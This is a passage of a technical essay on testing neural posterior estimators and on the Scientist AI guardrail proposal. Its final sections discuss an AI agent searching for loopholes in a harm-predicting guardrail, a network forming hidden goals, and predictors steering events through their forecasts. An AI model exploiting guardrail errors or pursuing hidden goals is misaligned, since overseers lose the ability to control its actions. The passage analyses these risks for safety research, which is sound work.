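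The departure was also useful, because Raventós and colleagues wanted a network that could solve new tasks. The conflict disappears if the simulator draws new parameters every time, because the network then trains on the full Gaussian prior and ridge regression is the target. The result matters most when developers reuse a stored set of simulations. The network may then generalise well for reasons that the theory of the loss minimum does not explain, and its answers may not match the posterior for the examples it trained on.

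### Scientific simulators and overconfidence

Scientific simulators usually allow fewer training examples than these experiments used. In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) tested NPE, related neural methods and approximate Bayesian computation on ten problems with reference posteriors, which they obtained from exact methods or long sampling runs. They ran the methods with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations. The neural methods generally did better than approximate Bayesian computation, but none was best on every problem.

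Accuracy generally improved with the number of simulations, and for many combinations of method and problem it had not levelled off at 100,000. Even with that many simulations, a classifier could easily distinguish the approximate samples from the reference samples on the harder problems. This is consistent with the slow convergence rates that theory gives for posteriors with little smoothness. Sequential methods, which use early results to choose simulations that resemble the observed data, were more accurate for the same number of simulations. But they give up amortization, because the chosen simulations suit only one dataset.

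It also matters whether the approximate posterior is too narrow or too wide. Suppose a physicist rejects a theory when its predicted constant lies outside a 95% credible interval. The physicist may reject a correct theory if the interval is too narrow, whereas an interval that is too wide merely fails to rule out a wrong one. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, therefore argues that overconfidence does more harm to science than excessive caution.

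Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022), in *A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, looked for overconfidence by measuring expected coverage, which the next section explains. This measure doesn't require the exact posterior, so it can be used on more realistic simulators, but it doesn't give the distance from q to p. Every algorithm they tested, including NPE, two other families of neural methods and approximate Bayesian computation, could produce overconfident posteriors. Larger simulation budgets usually reduced the overconfidence but didn't guarantee that it would disappear. Averaging the posteriors of several networks gave more reliable results, because the average is wider than the individual posteriors where the networks disagree.

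Delaunoy's thesis builds on this study and develops two remedies. One of them, called balancing, began with neural ratio estimation. This method trains a classifier to distinguish pairs of parameter and data that the simulator produced together from pairs in which the data come from a different simulation. Let d(θ, x) be the probability it gives to the first case for parameter θ and data x. The best possible classifier is

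d*(θ, x) = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)]

The ratio d*/(1 − d*) equals p(θ|x)/p(θ), so multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. In the disease test, the best output, d*, for "ill" and "positive" is 0.94. The corresponding ratio is about 15.4, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.01 gives a posterior of 0.154.

A classifier is balanced if its average output on matched pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs add up to one. The best classifier, d*, is balanced because its sum is the integral of d* × [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)], which equals the integral of p(θ, x), which is one. Adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss therefore doesn't change the minimum.

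The condition favours caution because, for any balanced classifier, the average of d*/d over matched pairs is at least one. Let m be d × [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)]. Balance means that m integrates to one, so m is a probability density. The average of d*/d is the integral of p(θ, x)²/m, which is at least one by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In this averaged sense, a balanced classifier does not give matched pairs more support than the exact posterior would.

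The guarantee holds only on average, so a balanced network can still be overconfident on particular datasets. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 is also balanced, but it returns the prior. Balancing therefore has to be combined with the ordinary loss, which rewards informative answers. Delaunoy extends the method to NPE and other algorithms and reports that the balanced versions are often either close to calibrated or underconfident.

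The other remedy, which Delaunoy uses for simulators that take too much computation to run many times, is a Bayesian neural network. With few simulations, many different settings of the weights fit the training data, and averaging over them widens the posterior. This requires a suitable prior over the weights, and the thesis develops one for simulation-based inference. The resulting posteriors were less overconfident than those of similar methods without Bayesian networks.

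With either remedy, if the simulations run out while q is still far from p, q is more likely to overstate uncertainty than to understate it. Neither remedy makes q converge to p faster.

### From small problems to large ones

A success on a small problem proves that ordinary training can find a close approximation to the exact posterior, which the theorems about minima and representation don't establish. A failure is harder to interpret, because a small network's failure may be weak evidence about a larger network of the same design. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer networks failed on a problem that networks with eight layers and more training nearly solved. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless argue that a model that can't perform Bayesian inference on their tasks can't do so in natural language either.

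Networks also succeed more easily on these problems than on others. Researchers can compare a network with the exact posterior only if they can compute that posterior, which usually means that an efficient algorithm exists. The network can then succeed by learning something similar to that algorithm. People most need inference networks for problems that have no efficient algorithm, and the results on one-way functions suggest that some of these problems can't be solved by any network of practical size. Among the problems that Feder and Urbanke studied, the one with hidden tables is closer to this situation, because exact inference has to sum over 259 million possibilities. It was also among those that needed the most layers and training.

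The difference in scale is also large. Feder and Urbanke's biggest networks have about 26 million weights and at most 64 symbols. In their problems, the prior is explicit and every sequence is a new draw from it. Nobody can write down such a prior for real text, and they note that when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, there is no exact predictor for a network to match.

Small problems make it easier to find the rare errors that averages hide, because a researcher who can compute p for any query can search for the queries with the largest error instead of relying on random ones. None of the studies in this section reports such a search.

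Hard problems can have known posteriors too, if the simulator keeps the answer. A program that multiplies two large random primes can store the factors and use them to check a network's answer for every product, without factoring anything. Researchers could use larger and larger primes to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy grows as inference becomes harder.

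## Tests for use when the true posterior is unknown

Simulation can test an inference network even when the target posterior can't be computed, because the program that generates each dataset also records the parameters it used. Those parameters are a single sample from the target posterior for that dataset. One sample gives little information about a posterior, but samples from thousands of datasets can expose many kinds of error. Other tests compare the network's outputs with an unnormalised score or with one another.

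### Ranks and coverage

Simulation-based calibration (SBC), which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Draw L samples from the network's posterior for that dataset.
3. Count how many samples are smaller than the true parameter. This is its rank, from 0 to L.
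4. Repeat for many datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network is exact, the true parameter and the L samples come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A hump in the middle means the network's posteriors are too wide on average, and peaks at both ends mean they are too narrow. A slope indicates bias. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated datasets for each bar of the histogram.

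Each rank describes only one number. Suppose a network outputs the forward-KL fit from the two-variable Gaussian example, which has the correct variances for z₁ and z₂ but leaves out their correlation of 0.9. The ranks of z₁ and z₂ are both uniform, so SBC finds no error. Testing the difference z₁ − z₂ would reveal the error, because the fit greatly overstates its variance, but someone has to think of testing it. With 256 parameters there are 32,640 such differences, and testing them all requires a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms.

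Expected coverage, the measure used for the overconfidence results in the previous section, tests all the parameters together. For each simulated dataset, the tester finds the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the network's probability and checks whether it contains the true parameters. If the network is exact, the region contains them 95% of the time, and the same holds for every other level. The usual calculation needs the network's probability density, which is hard to compute for some generative models.

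*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) ran both tests on a network that infers four parameters of a model of brain activity. SBC showed no problem for any of the four parameters, but expected coverage revealed a mismatch. But both tests average over datasets, so posteriors that are too narrow for some datasets can cancel out others that are too wide.

### A network that ignores the data

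A network that ignores the result of the disease test and always gives a 0.01 probability of illness is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of simulated patients are ill. Its expected coverage is also correct, because its 99% region contains only "healthy", the true state of 99% of patients. But the correct probability of illness after a positive result is 0.154, so the region contains the true state for only 84.6% of patients who test positive. It contains the true state for 99.9% of those who test negative, and the average over all patients is 99%.

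Calibration therefore does not imply the correct posterior. Hermans and colleagues note that, in any model, a network that returns the prior is calibrated. They recommend also measuring the information gain, the average increase in the log probability of the true parameter from prior to posterior. The gain is 0.023 nats for the exact posterior and zero for the network that always answers 0.01. In a real problem nobody knows the correct gain, so a low value could mean either that the approximation is poor or that the data are uninformative.

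*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) changes SBC so that it can detect this failure. It ranks quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters, and particularly recommends the joint likelihood of the data. In the disease test, the likelihood favours "ill" after a positive result and "healthy" after a negative one. The true state is the favoured one for 95.0% of simulated patients, but samples from the network that always answers 0.01 match the favoured state only 93.3% of the time. A few thousand simulated patients are enough to show the difference. But many scientific simulators have no likelihood that a program can evaluate, so they need another approach.

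### Distances from random points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduces TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points), a test that needs only samples. For each simulated dataset, the tester picks a random reference point in parameter space and draws samples from the network. The test statistic is the fraction of samples that lie closer to the reference point than the true parameter does. If the network is exact, this fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

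Lemos and colleagues prove that the network's posterior is correct if the densities are continuous and the TARP fractions are uniform for every possible way of choosing the reference point from the data. Ordinary coverage offers no such guarantee. Lemos and colleagues also constructed a bias that varies with the true parameter so that ordinary coverage looks perfect, and TARP detected it.

If the network returns the prior and the reference points do not depend on the data, TARP does not detect the failure. Lemos and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 measurements of an unknown mean. The prior on the mean has a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement has an error of about 0.1. If the reference point is the first measurement, the true mean is usually within about 0.1 of it, but at most 8% of samples from the prior are that close. The fraction of samples closer to the reference point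 than the true mean is therefore usually small. In their experiment, reference points at a random distance from the first measurement exposed the failure with 500 simulated datasets.

In practice, a test can try only some of the ways of choosing reference points, and each distance compresses all the parameters into one number. This makes errors harder to find in high dimensions. For example, if the posterior is a standard Gaussian over 256 parameters and the reference point is drawn from the same distribution, the squared distances from the samples to the reference point have a standard deviation of about 39. If the network is wrong by one standard deviation on one parameter, the average squared distance typically changes by only about 2.

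### Classifiers as tests

The previous section described classifiers trained to tell a network's samples from exact ones. Without exact samples, a tester can use a classifier two-sample test (C2ST) on pairs of parameters and data. One class contains pairs from the simulator. The other keeps each simulated dataset but replaces its parameters with a sample from the network. The tester trains a classifier on some of these pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the network's posterior is correct, even the best classifier is right only half the time.

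This test can detect a network that always outputs 0.01, because "ill" and "positive" occur together 15 times as often in the simulator's pairs as in the network's. But such pairs are rare in both groups, so the best possible accuracy is 50.8%. It takes about 14,000 test pairs for the excess over 50% to reach twice its standard error.

Accuracy near 50% can also mean that the classifier is poor. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2025), in *Conformal C2ST*, reduce this problem by ranking the classifier's score for each network pair among its scores for m simulator pairs. If the network is exact, the ranks are uniform no matter how bad the classifier is, so a bad classifier cannot cause extra false alarms.

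Ranks can remain informative even when a classifier's accuracy is close to chance. For example, say the true parameter follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network's samples have mean 0.5 and the same variance. The best classifier puts its boundary at 0.25 and is right 59.9% of the time. A badly trained one with its boundary at 3 assigns almost every sample to the simulator and is right only 50.2% of the time. It still scores larger values as more likely to come from the network, so its ranks are as informative as the best classifier's. Ranks become useless only when the classifier's ordering is unrelated to the real difference between the two distributions.

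Bansal and colleagues compared the tests on the problem of reconstructing a 16 by 16 pixel galaxy image from a distorted view. They had an exact sampler and a biased one, which they could mix in any proportion. The table gives the share of 50 repetitions in which each test reported an error, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The draw counts cover what the test statistic requires for 1,000 simulated datasets and exclude the data for training a classifier.

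| Test | Draws | Exact sampler | 70% biased | Fully biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 200,000 from the network | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| TARP | 200,000 from the network | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| Ordinary C2ST | 1,000 from each source | 2% | 76% | 100% |
| Conformal C2ST, one shared comparison set | 1,000 from each source | 2% | 92% | 100% |
| Conformal C2ST, new comparison set each time | 1,000 from the network, 50,000 from the simulator | 5% | 98% | 100% |

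SBC flagged the fully biased sampler no more often than its false-alarm rate. Lemos and colleagues reported that TARP clearly separated the exact and biased samplers in their original version of this problem, so its 24% here suggests that its power depends heavily on the set-up. Conformal tests also lose power when the classifier is poor enough. When Bansal and colleagues blended the classifier's weights with 80% random weights, ordinary C2ST detected the full bias 40% of the time and the two conformal versions 74% and 86%. At 95% random weights, none exceeded 16%.

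### Checks at the observed dataset

A scientist usually cares most about one dataset, but all the tests so far can miss an error that affects only a few datasets. Linhart and colleagues train the same kind of classifier on pairs from the whole range of simulated data, then apply it only to parameters drawn from the network's posterior for the observed dataset. They measure how far the classifier's probabilities are from one half. For the network that always outputs 0.01, the best classifier would assign a 94% probability that a pair of "ill" and a positive result came from the simulator.

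Shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier many times shows how much deviation chance alone produces. If the network is a normalizing flow, converting its samples back into the Gaussian noise that produced them can avoid most of this computation. The noise has the same distribution for every flow, so the classifiers used to estimate the chance level can be reused for several networks and datasets.

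In a test problem with two parameters, this faster version reached its maximum power with 2,000 simulated pairs. For the model of brain activity, Linhart and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, in addition to the 50,000 that trained the network. For one parameter, the measured error was small in the middle of the prior range and grew towards both ends. The global tests could not show this pattern.

However, the classifier's training is also amortized and includes few pairs near a rare dataset, so the classifier may be inaccurate for the same datasets as the network it is meant to check. In a problem with five parameters and eight data values, the local measure of error fell much faster with additional network training than the error measured by a classifier with access to exact posterior samples. A developer relying on the local measure would have overestimated how quickly the network was converging.

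*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) presents another way to test the network on the observed dataset. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes it, the tester draws parameters from the network's posterior for the observed data and simulates a new dataset from each draw. The tester then gives the network the observed data together with each new dataset, and ranks the drawn parameter among samples from the resulting posterior. If the network is exact, the ranks are uniform, because the posterior for the observed data serves as the prior for the new data.

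An inference network needs only another pass for each new dataset, whereas MCMC needs another long run. But the network must handle the combined dataset, which is larger than the observed one. Säilynoja and colleagues include a neuroscience model with amortized inference among their three case studies.

Posterior SBC tests whether the network updates consistently, but it takes the starting posterior from the network itself. Suppose a network gives a 5% chance of illness after one positive result, then applies Bayes' rule correctly to a second, independent positive result. It gives 49%, when the correct figure is 77%. The ranks are still uniform, because 5% of the simulated patients are ill. Similarly, if the network misses a region of likely parameters, none of the new datasets will come from that region.

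### Importance weights

When a program can calculate the prior times the likelihood, the weights from importance sampling also provide a test for a single dataset, without any simulation. If the network is exact, all the weights are equal. The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights w are:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size of a set of importance weights is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 equal weights, it is 1,000. If 999 samples have weight 1 and one has weight 1,000, it is 1,999² / 1,000,999, or about 4. The 1,000 samples are then worth only about four equally weighted ones, and the network's posterior is a poor match for the target.

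A high value proves less, because the calculation includes only regions where the network has produced samples. In the earlier example of two regions, the network is exact within A but almost never samples from B. There is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,000 samples comes from B, in which case all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the best possible result. If a sample from B did appear, its weight would be three million times that of the others and the effective sample size would be about 1.

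SBC and coverage can expose a missed region like this if some simulated datasets are similar to the observed one, because their true parameters would often lie in B. This doesn't work when the model almost never generates such datasets, which is the main reason for training from a score.

In high dimensions, the effective sample size falls even when the error in each parameter is small. If the parameters are independent and the mismatch in each one alone would reduce 1,000 samples to an effective 950, then 100 parameters together reduce them to about 6. A low value in a large problem therefore does not necessarily mean that any individual parameter is badly wrong.

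### Coherence

The rules of probability provide tests that need neither true parameters nor a score. For example, the probability of illness before the test must equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how often each result occurs. For the exact answers, 0.0585 × 0.154 + 0.9415 × 0.00106 gives 0.01. If a network outputs 0.10 after a positive result and is otherwise correct, the average is about 0.007 instead of 0.01. The tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

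A similar rule applies to predictions as data arrive. If the order of the observations does not matter, the current prediction must equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each possible observation. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the clinic whose prevalence is either 1% or 5%, the first patient is ill with probability 0.03. The prediction for the second patient is 0.0433 if the first is ill and 0.0296 if not. The weighted average, 0.03 × 0.0433 + 0.97 × 0.0296, is 0.03, the same as the prediction for the first patient.

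This test can detect the error that Cannella and colleagues found in transformers given more data than in training. In the clinic, such a network predicts 4.3% after either one or two ill patients, and it would predict 3.7% after one ill and one healthy patient. After one ill patient, the weighted average of the two possible next predictions is 3.8%, but it should equal the current prediction of 4.3%.

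Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to language models of that time. They found violations and concluded that the models were not doing Bayesian inference on the data in their prompts. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, attribute such violations to positional encoding, which makes predictions depend on the order of the data. They argue that the models come close to Bayesian predictions when their predictions are averaged over different orders. Neither result refutes convergence for networks trained on a known prior. For instance, the predictions of Feder and Urbanke's coin-tossing transformers were so close to exact that they must nearly satisfy the martingale property on typical sequences from the training prior.

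A network can pass these tests and still output wrong probabilities. The network that always outputs 0.01 is perfectly coherent, since a constant prediction always equals its own average. A network trained by mistake on a prevalence of 5% outputs 0.486 after a positive result. Its outputs are also coherent, because they are the conditional probabilities of a consistent model, and coherence tests cannot show whether that model is the intended one.

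### Correcting coverage with real data

When a network predicts observable outcomes, developers can also compare its predictions with the actual outcomes. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, September 2026) does this for TabPFN and TabICL, two PFNs that are also called tabular foundation models.

They also corrected the coverage with split conformal prediction, which holds back some rows with known outcomes. For each of these rows, the procedure finds the smallest highest-density region that contains the actual outcome and records the probability the model assigns to that region. If the model is accurate, 95% of these probabilities are below 0.95. If it is overconfident, fewer are, and the procedure uses a cut-off above 0.95 for new predictions. With 1,024 held-back rows, the cut-off is the 974th smallest probability. If the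 new rows come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, the corrected regions contain the outcome at least 95% of the time on average.

Every method in the comparison had the same 1,536 labelled rows. The uncorrected models used all of them as context, while the corrected models used 512 as context and the rest for calibration. On nine artificial problems, the uncorrected models' nominal 95% regions contained the outcome 88.2% to 94.5% of the time for TabPFN and 92.9% to 97.9% of the time for TabICL. With the correction, coverage was between 94.7% and 95.5% for both models on every problem.

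On the artificial problems, Park and colleagues could also calculate the coverage for each input. They averaged its distance from 95% across inputs, so excess coverage for some could not offset a shortfall for others. In one ten-dimensional problem, the correction reduced TabPFN's average distance from 6.9 to 1.6 percentage points. But the distance increased in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and problem. For TabICL on a rapidly oscillating function, it rose from 3.0 to 3.4 points, even though the average coverage moved closer to 95%. The corrected predictions used fewer rows as context, which may explain part of the increase.

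Results on a real dataset of scientific journals were similar. The correction raised average coverage from 91.5% to 94.8% for TabPFN and from 92.9% to 94.9% for TabICL, and it reduced the average coverage error within groups of similar journals for both. For individual groups, it reduced the error in only 48% to 71% of comparisons for TabPFN and 41% to 61% for TabICL, depending on how Park and colleagues divided the journals. It also made the regions longer on average.

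Conformal correction applies a single cut-off to every input, so raising it widens regions that were already wide enough along with those that were too narrow. In the disease test, the network that always outputs 0.01 has 99% coverage on average, so a conformal correction with a 99% target would leave it almost unchanged. Its region would still miss the true state of 15.4% of patients who test positive. Checking coverage on a separate held-out set of positive results would reveal the problem, but a panel of forty tests has far too many possible combinations of results to calibrate each one separately.

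## What the claim supports in the Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to use an inference network for decisions in which a wrong probability could cause serious harm. Their Scientist AI could help scientists compare hypotheses and could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The predictor estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high.

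In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how such a predictor would learn. Software first converts each source into a statement that is definitely true or false. For example, if a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, the software records that the society made this claim. The predictor then has to infer whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. Training moves the predictor towards the posterior probability of each statement given this fixed dataset.

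The conversion determines what the network would converge to. A network trained to imitate text learns how likely people are to write that a drug is safe, whereas the Scientist AI should learn how likely the drug is to be safe.

### The 2025 argument

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two networks. A world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. They compare this division to Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could surpass human players because the rules let it generate as many practice games as it needed. The world model would similarly supply unlimited synthetic examples for the inference machine, so the researchers expect a larger network always to give better answers.

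The comparison with Go is also imperfect because the rules of Go are known exactly, whereas the world model is itself a neural network that has to learn the posterior over theories. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 20% gives a chemical a 90% chance of being toxic, and the other theories give it a 1% chance. The correct answer is 18.8%. If the world model misses the first theory, its synthetic examples imply 1%, and training the inference machine for longer only brings its estimate closer to 1%.

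The two networks may also depend on each other. To score a theory, the world model needs the likelihood of the data under that theory, which often takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate it. They expect the estimates to be too low for theories whose predictions require a lot of computation, so those theories would get a lower posterior probability. They see this as a benefit because, for large molecules, the system would favour chemistry over quantum equations it cannot solve. But a theory that correctly predicts a rare harm could lose weight for the same reason. With finite compute, errors in the inference machine can therefore change the distribution it learns from.

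### What the 2026 paper proves and assumes

The 2026 paper replaces this informal argument with a series of explicit steps. Only some of them are theorems:

| Step | What it states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Only the exact posterior has a loss of zero | A requirement for a future design |
| Convergence | As training continues, the share of deployment queries with more than a tiny error goes to zero | Assumption |
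| Epistemic caution | Unjustified confidence becomes rare | Proof from the convergence assumption |
| Decisions with a margin | An estimate far enough below a threshold means the exact posterior is below it too | Informal argument from convergence and an error bound |
| Safety in the limit | The system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior | Informal argument from accuracy, plus an assumption that the exact posterior is safe to use |
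| Dangerous predictors | Training is unlikely to produce one | Proof from a condition on training, with informal arguments that the resulting bound is small |

Bengio and colleagues specify the objective only by its properties. It must be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, and if it approaches zero, the answer to every query must approach the posterior, provided every query has a possible premise. They do not give a formula that a developer could compute for statements in ordinary language. Trajectory balance has the right minimum, but it needs a score for every theory, and the theories here are causal models of the world written as programs.

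Even with a suitable objective, training may not bring the loss close to zero. The paper fills this gap by assuming convergence, and it leaves corrections for finite data and compute outside its scope. One proof relies on a stronger assumption, that convergence holds on every individual query. Because the paper limits query length, there are finitely many queries, so convergence on each one would eventually bound the error on all of them at once. But with a limit of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible strings. Training can cover only a negligible share of them, and the proof gives no indication of how long convergence would take.

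Epistemic caution concerns answers that are much more confident than the posterior justifies. At a level of 2%, a query counts as a failure if the predictor gives a probability below 1% when the posterior is above 2%, or above 99% when the posterior is below 98%. Every failure is therefore an error of more than one percentage point, and if the share of errors that large goes to zero, so does the share of failures. This proves the proposition, which thus restates the convergence assumption in terms that suit safety decisions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

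They also make a weaker claim about compute than they did in 2025. For a predictor that classifies statements as true, false or unknown, they write that the error rate "need not decrease monotonically" with finite data or computation. A threshold can cause this even when the predicted probabilities become steadily more accurate. Suppose the exact probability of harm is 1.2%, the guardrail blocks anything above 1%, and successive versions of the predictor output 2%, 0.9% and 1.2%. Each version is more accurate than the one before, but the middle version allows an action that the other two block.

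### A guardrail decision with a margin

If developers know how large the predictor's error can be, they can allow for it. Suppose the guardrail permits only actions with less than a 1% probability of harm, and the predictor's estimate is 0.4%. If the estimate is within 0.5 percentage points of the posterior, the posterior is at most 0.9%, so the guardrail can permit the action. If the error could be as large as 1 percentage point, the posterior could be 1.4%, so the guardrail has to block the action.

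With an error bound of 1 point, the guardrail would block everything, because the true probability of harm could be 1% even when the estimate is zero. The margin makes the system safer but less useful, and more compute helps only if it lowers the error bound. If society would accept only a probability below one in a million for some catastrophe, the error bound would also have to be below one in a million.

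The 2026 paper does not show how to calculate this bound. In principle, it could be derived from the average KL divergence. By the inequality derived earlier, an average below 0.00000005 nats would guarantee that at most 0.1% of queries have an error above 0.5 percentage points. But developers usually can't obtain that average from the log loss. Even if they could, the guarantee would still allow errors above 0.5 percentage points in about ten of 10,000 checked actions.

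The proposed confidence intervals for computational uncertainty could supply a bound, but they would be too narrow if training had missed an important hypothesis, as in the earlier two-region example. In his earlier essay, Bengio mentions a more ambitious option, in which a neural network would prove mathematically that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm above the threshold. His collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore this approach. Such a proof would also cover hypotheses that the predictor had missed, but it would require searching the whole space of hypotheses or ruling out large parts of it at once.

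The 2026 design also includes a way to improve individual estimates. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could affect the answer, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. Suppose the predictor's immediate estimate of harm from a medicine is 0.4%. The Explainer proposes that the batch might be contaminated. The predictor gives this a probability of 2%, and estimates the probability of harm as 40% with contamination and 0.1% without. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.9%. Since this differs from 0.4%, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, and with an error bound of 0.5 percentage points the guardrail would now block the medicine. If the Explainer never proposes contamination, the estimate remains 0.4%.

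As formally defined, the 2026 guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. This measures the system's own contribution to the risk, but it is more sensitive to small errors. If the estimated probability of harm is 0.4% with the answer and 0.2% without it, releasing the answer roughly doubles the estimated odds. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the true effect could be anything from no change to a fivefold increase.

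An agent may also choose its actions according to what the guardrail accepts. The convergence assumption refers to a fixed distribution of queries, but an agent searching for actions the guardrail accepts would shift its queries towards the predictor's current errors. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The 2025 proposal suggests rejecting suspicious queries or correcting the predictor with new explanations while it is running. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial queries to future work.

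### Safety in the limit

An appendix to the 2026 paper uses convergence to argue directly for safety. As the predictor approaches the posterior, its guardrail decisions should approach those of a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. (Decisions may fail to settle if the risk under the posterior is exactly at the threshold.) The added risk of the whole system then approaches what it would be with the exact posterior. If that risk is acceptable, the system is acceptably safe in the limit.

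The predictor may need to be extremely accurate before this limit is informative. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion probability without the system, and one deployment in a million includes a misjudged answer that causes it. Deploying the system then makes the catastrophe about a thousand times as likely.

The argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be a good enough guardrail over a whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues point out that many answers could each pass the guardrail and still cause serious harm together. For example, if 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and these increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a probability of one in a million into about 2%. If the number of answers is limited, designers could divide a total risk allowance among them, but they would first have to establish how the individual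 risks combine.

An experiment in the 2024 paper shows that the problem can arise without any error from an inference network. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards depended on which of 1,024 possible rules was true, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent started with equal probabilities for all the rules and updated them after each reward. One guardrail used the true rule to calculate the probability of an explosion. It prevented nearly all explosions at a low threshold, but they were frequent at a threshold of 10%. If every step carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones, and the agent generally earned less reward with it than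 with the guardrail that used the true rule.

The same paper proposes using the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of the average. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 99.5% and predicts no harm, while another has 0.5% and predicts certain harm. The average probability of harm is 0.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. A guardrail that counts the less probable theory as plausible blocks it. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

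Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the highest estimate among the plausible theories is never below the true probability of harm, with probability at least 1 − δ. The result requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. In the experiment, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. According to the paper, approximating the set of plausible theories is also much harder than approximating the posterior alone, so an inference network would have a harder task with this guardrail.

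### Why an unfinished predictor might still be safe

A guarantee of safety in the limit does not cover a predictor partway through training, which is the only kind developers will ever have. For this reason, the main theorem in the 2026 paper does not rely on convergence. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. They calculate the increase with the exact posterior, so a harm that the posterior does not predict does not count.

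The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random initialisation, before training, and let C_bad be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every training step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, if at most one in a trillion predictors in each band is dangerous at first, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the overall share of dangerous predictors is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It applies equally to predictors that have nearly converged and to those with a high loss, which may give many wrong answers.

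The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small enough. To explain why R_shell should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10^−20,000.

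The paper argues that C_bad should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Current chatbots receive such rewards when developers train them to produce responses that people like. The Scientist AI may learn to predict the effects of its answers, but developers must not use those effects to adjust it or to choose between versions. The paper formalises this requirement as a symmetry, so that swapping equally probable futures does not change training. In one example, a number moves up or down at random and the predictor's published forecasts influence the direction. A symmetric predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, because the symmetry leaves 0 unchanged.

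Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that a network might develop a hidden goal during training even though nothing rewards it. They reply that the bound applies whatever the cause of the errors. A hidden goal would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or produce a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, and the training loss penalises such errors. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Another objection is that nobody can compute the posterior exactly. They answer that limited compute causes errors and is a reason for caution, but gives the network no incentive to steer events.

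That answer is persuasive for errors scattered at random, but one flaw can cause many errors in the same direction. Suppose a predictor lacks the hypothesis that long conversations with a chatbot can make people dependent on it. It may underestimate the risk of all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 100 has this flaw, the share of dangerous predictors is about 1%, not 10^−20,000. The theorem still holds, because it doesn't assume independence, but its bound would be too weak to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety claim, and a missing hypothesis can make honest mistakes look coordinated.

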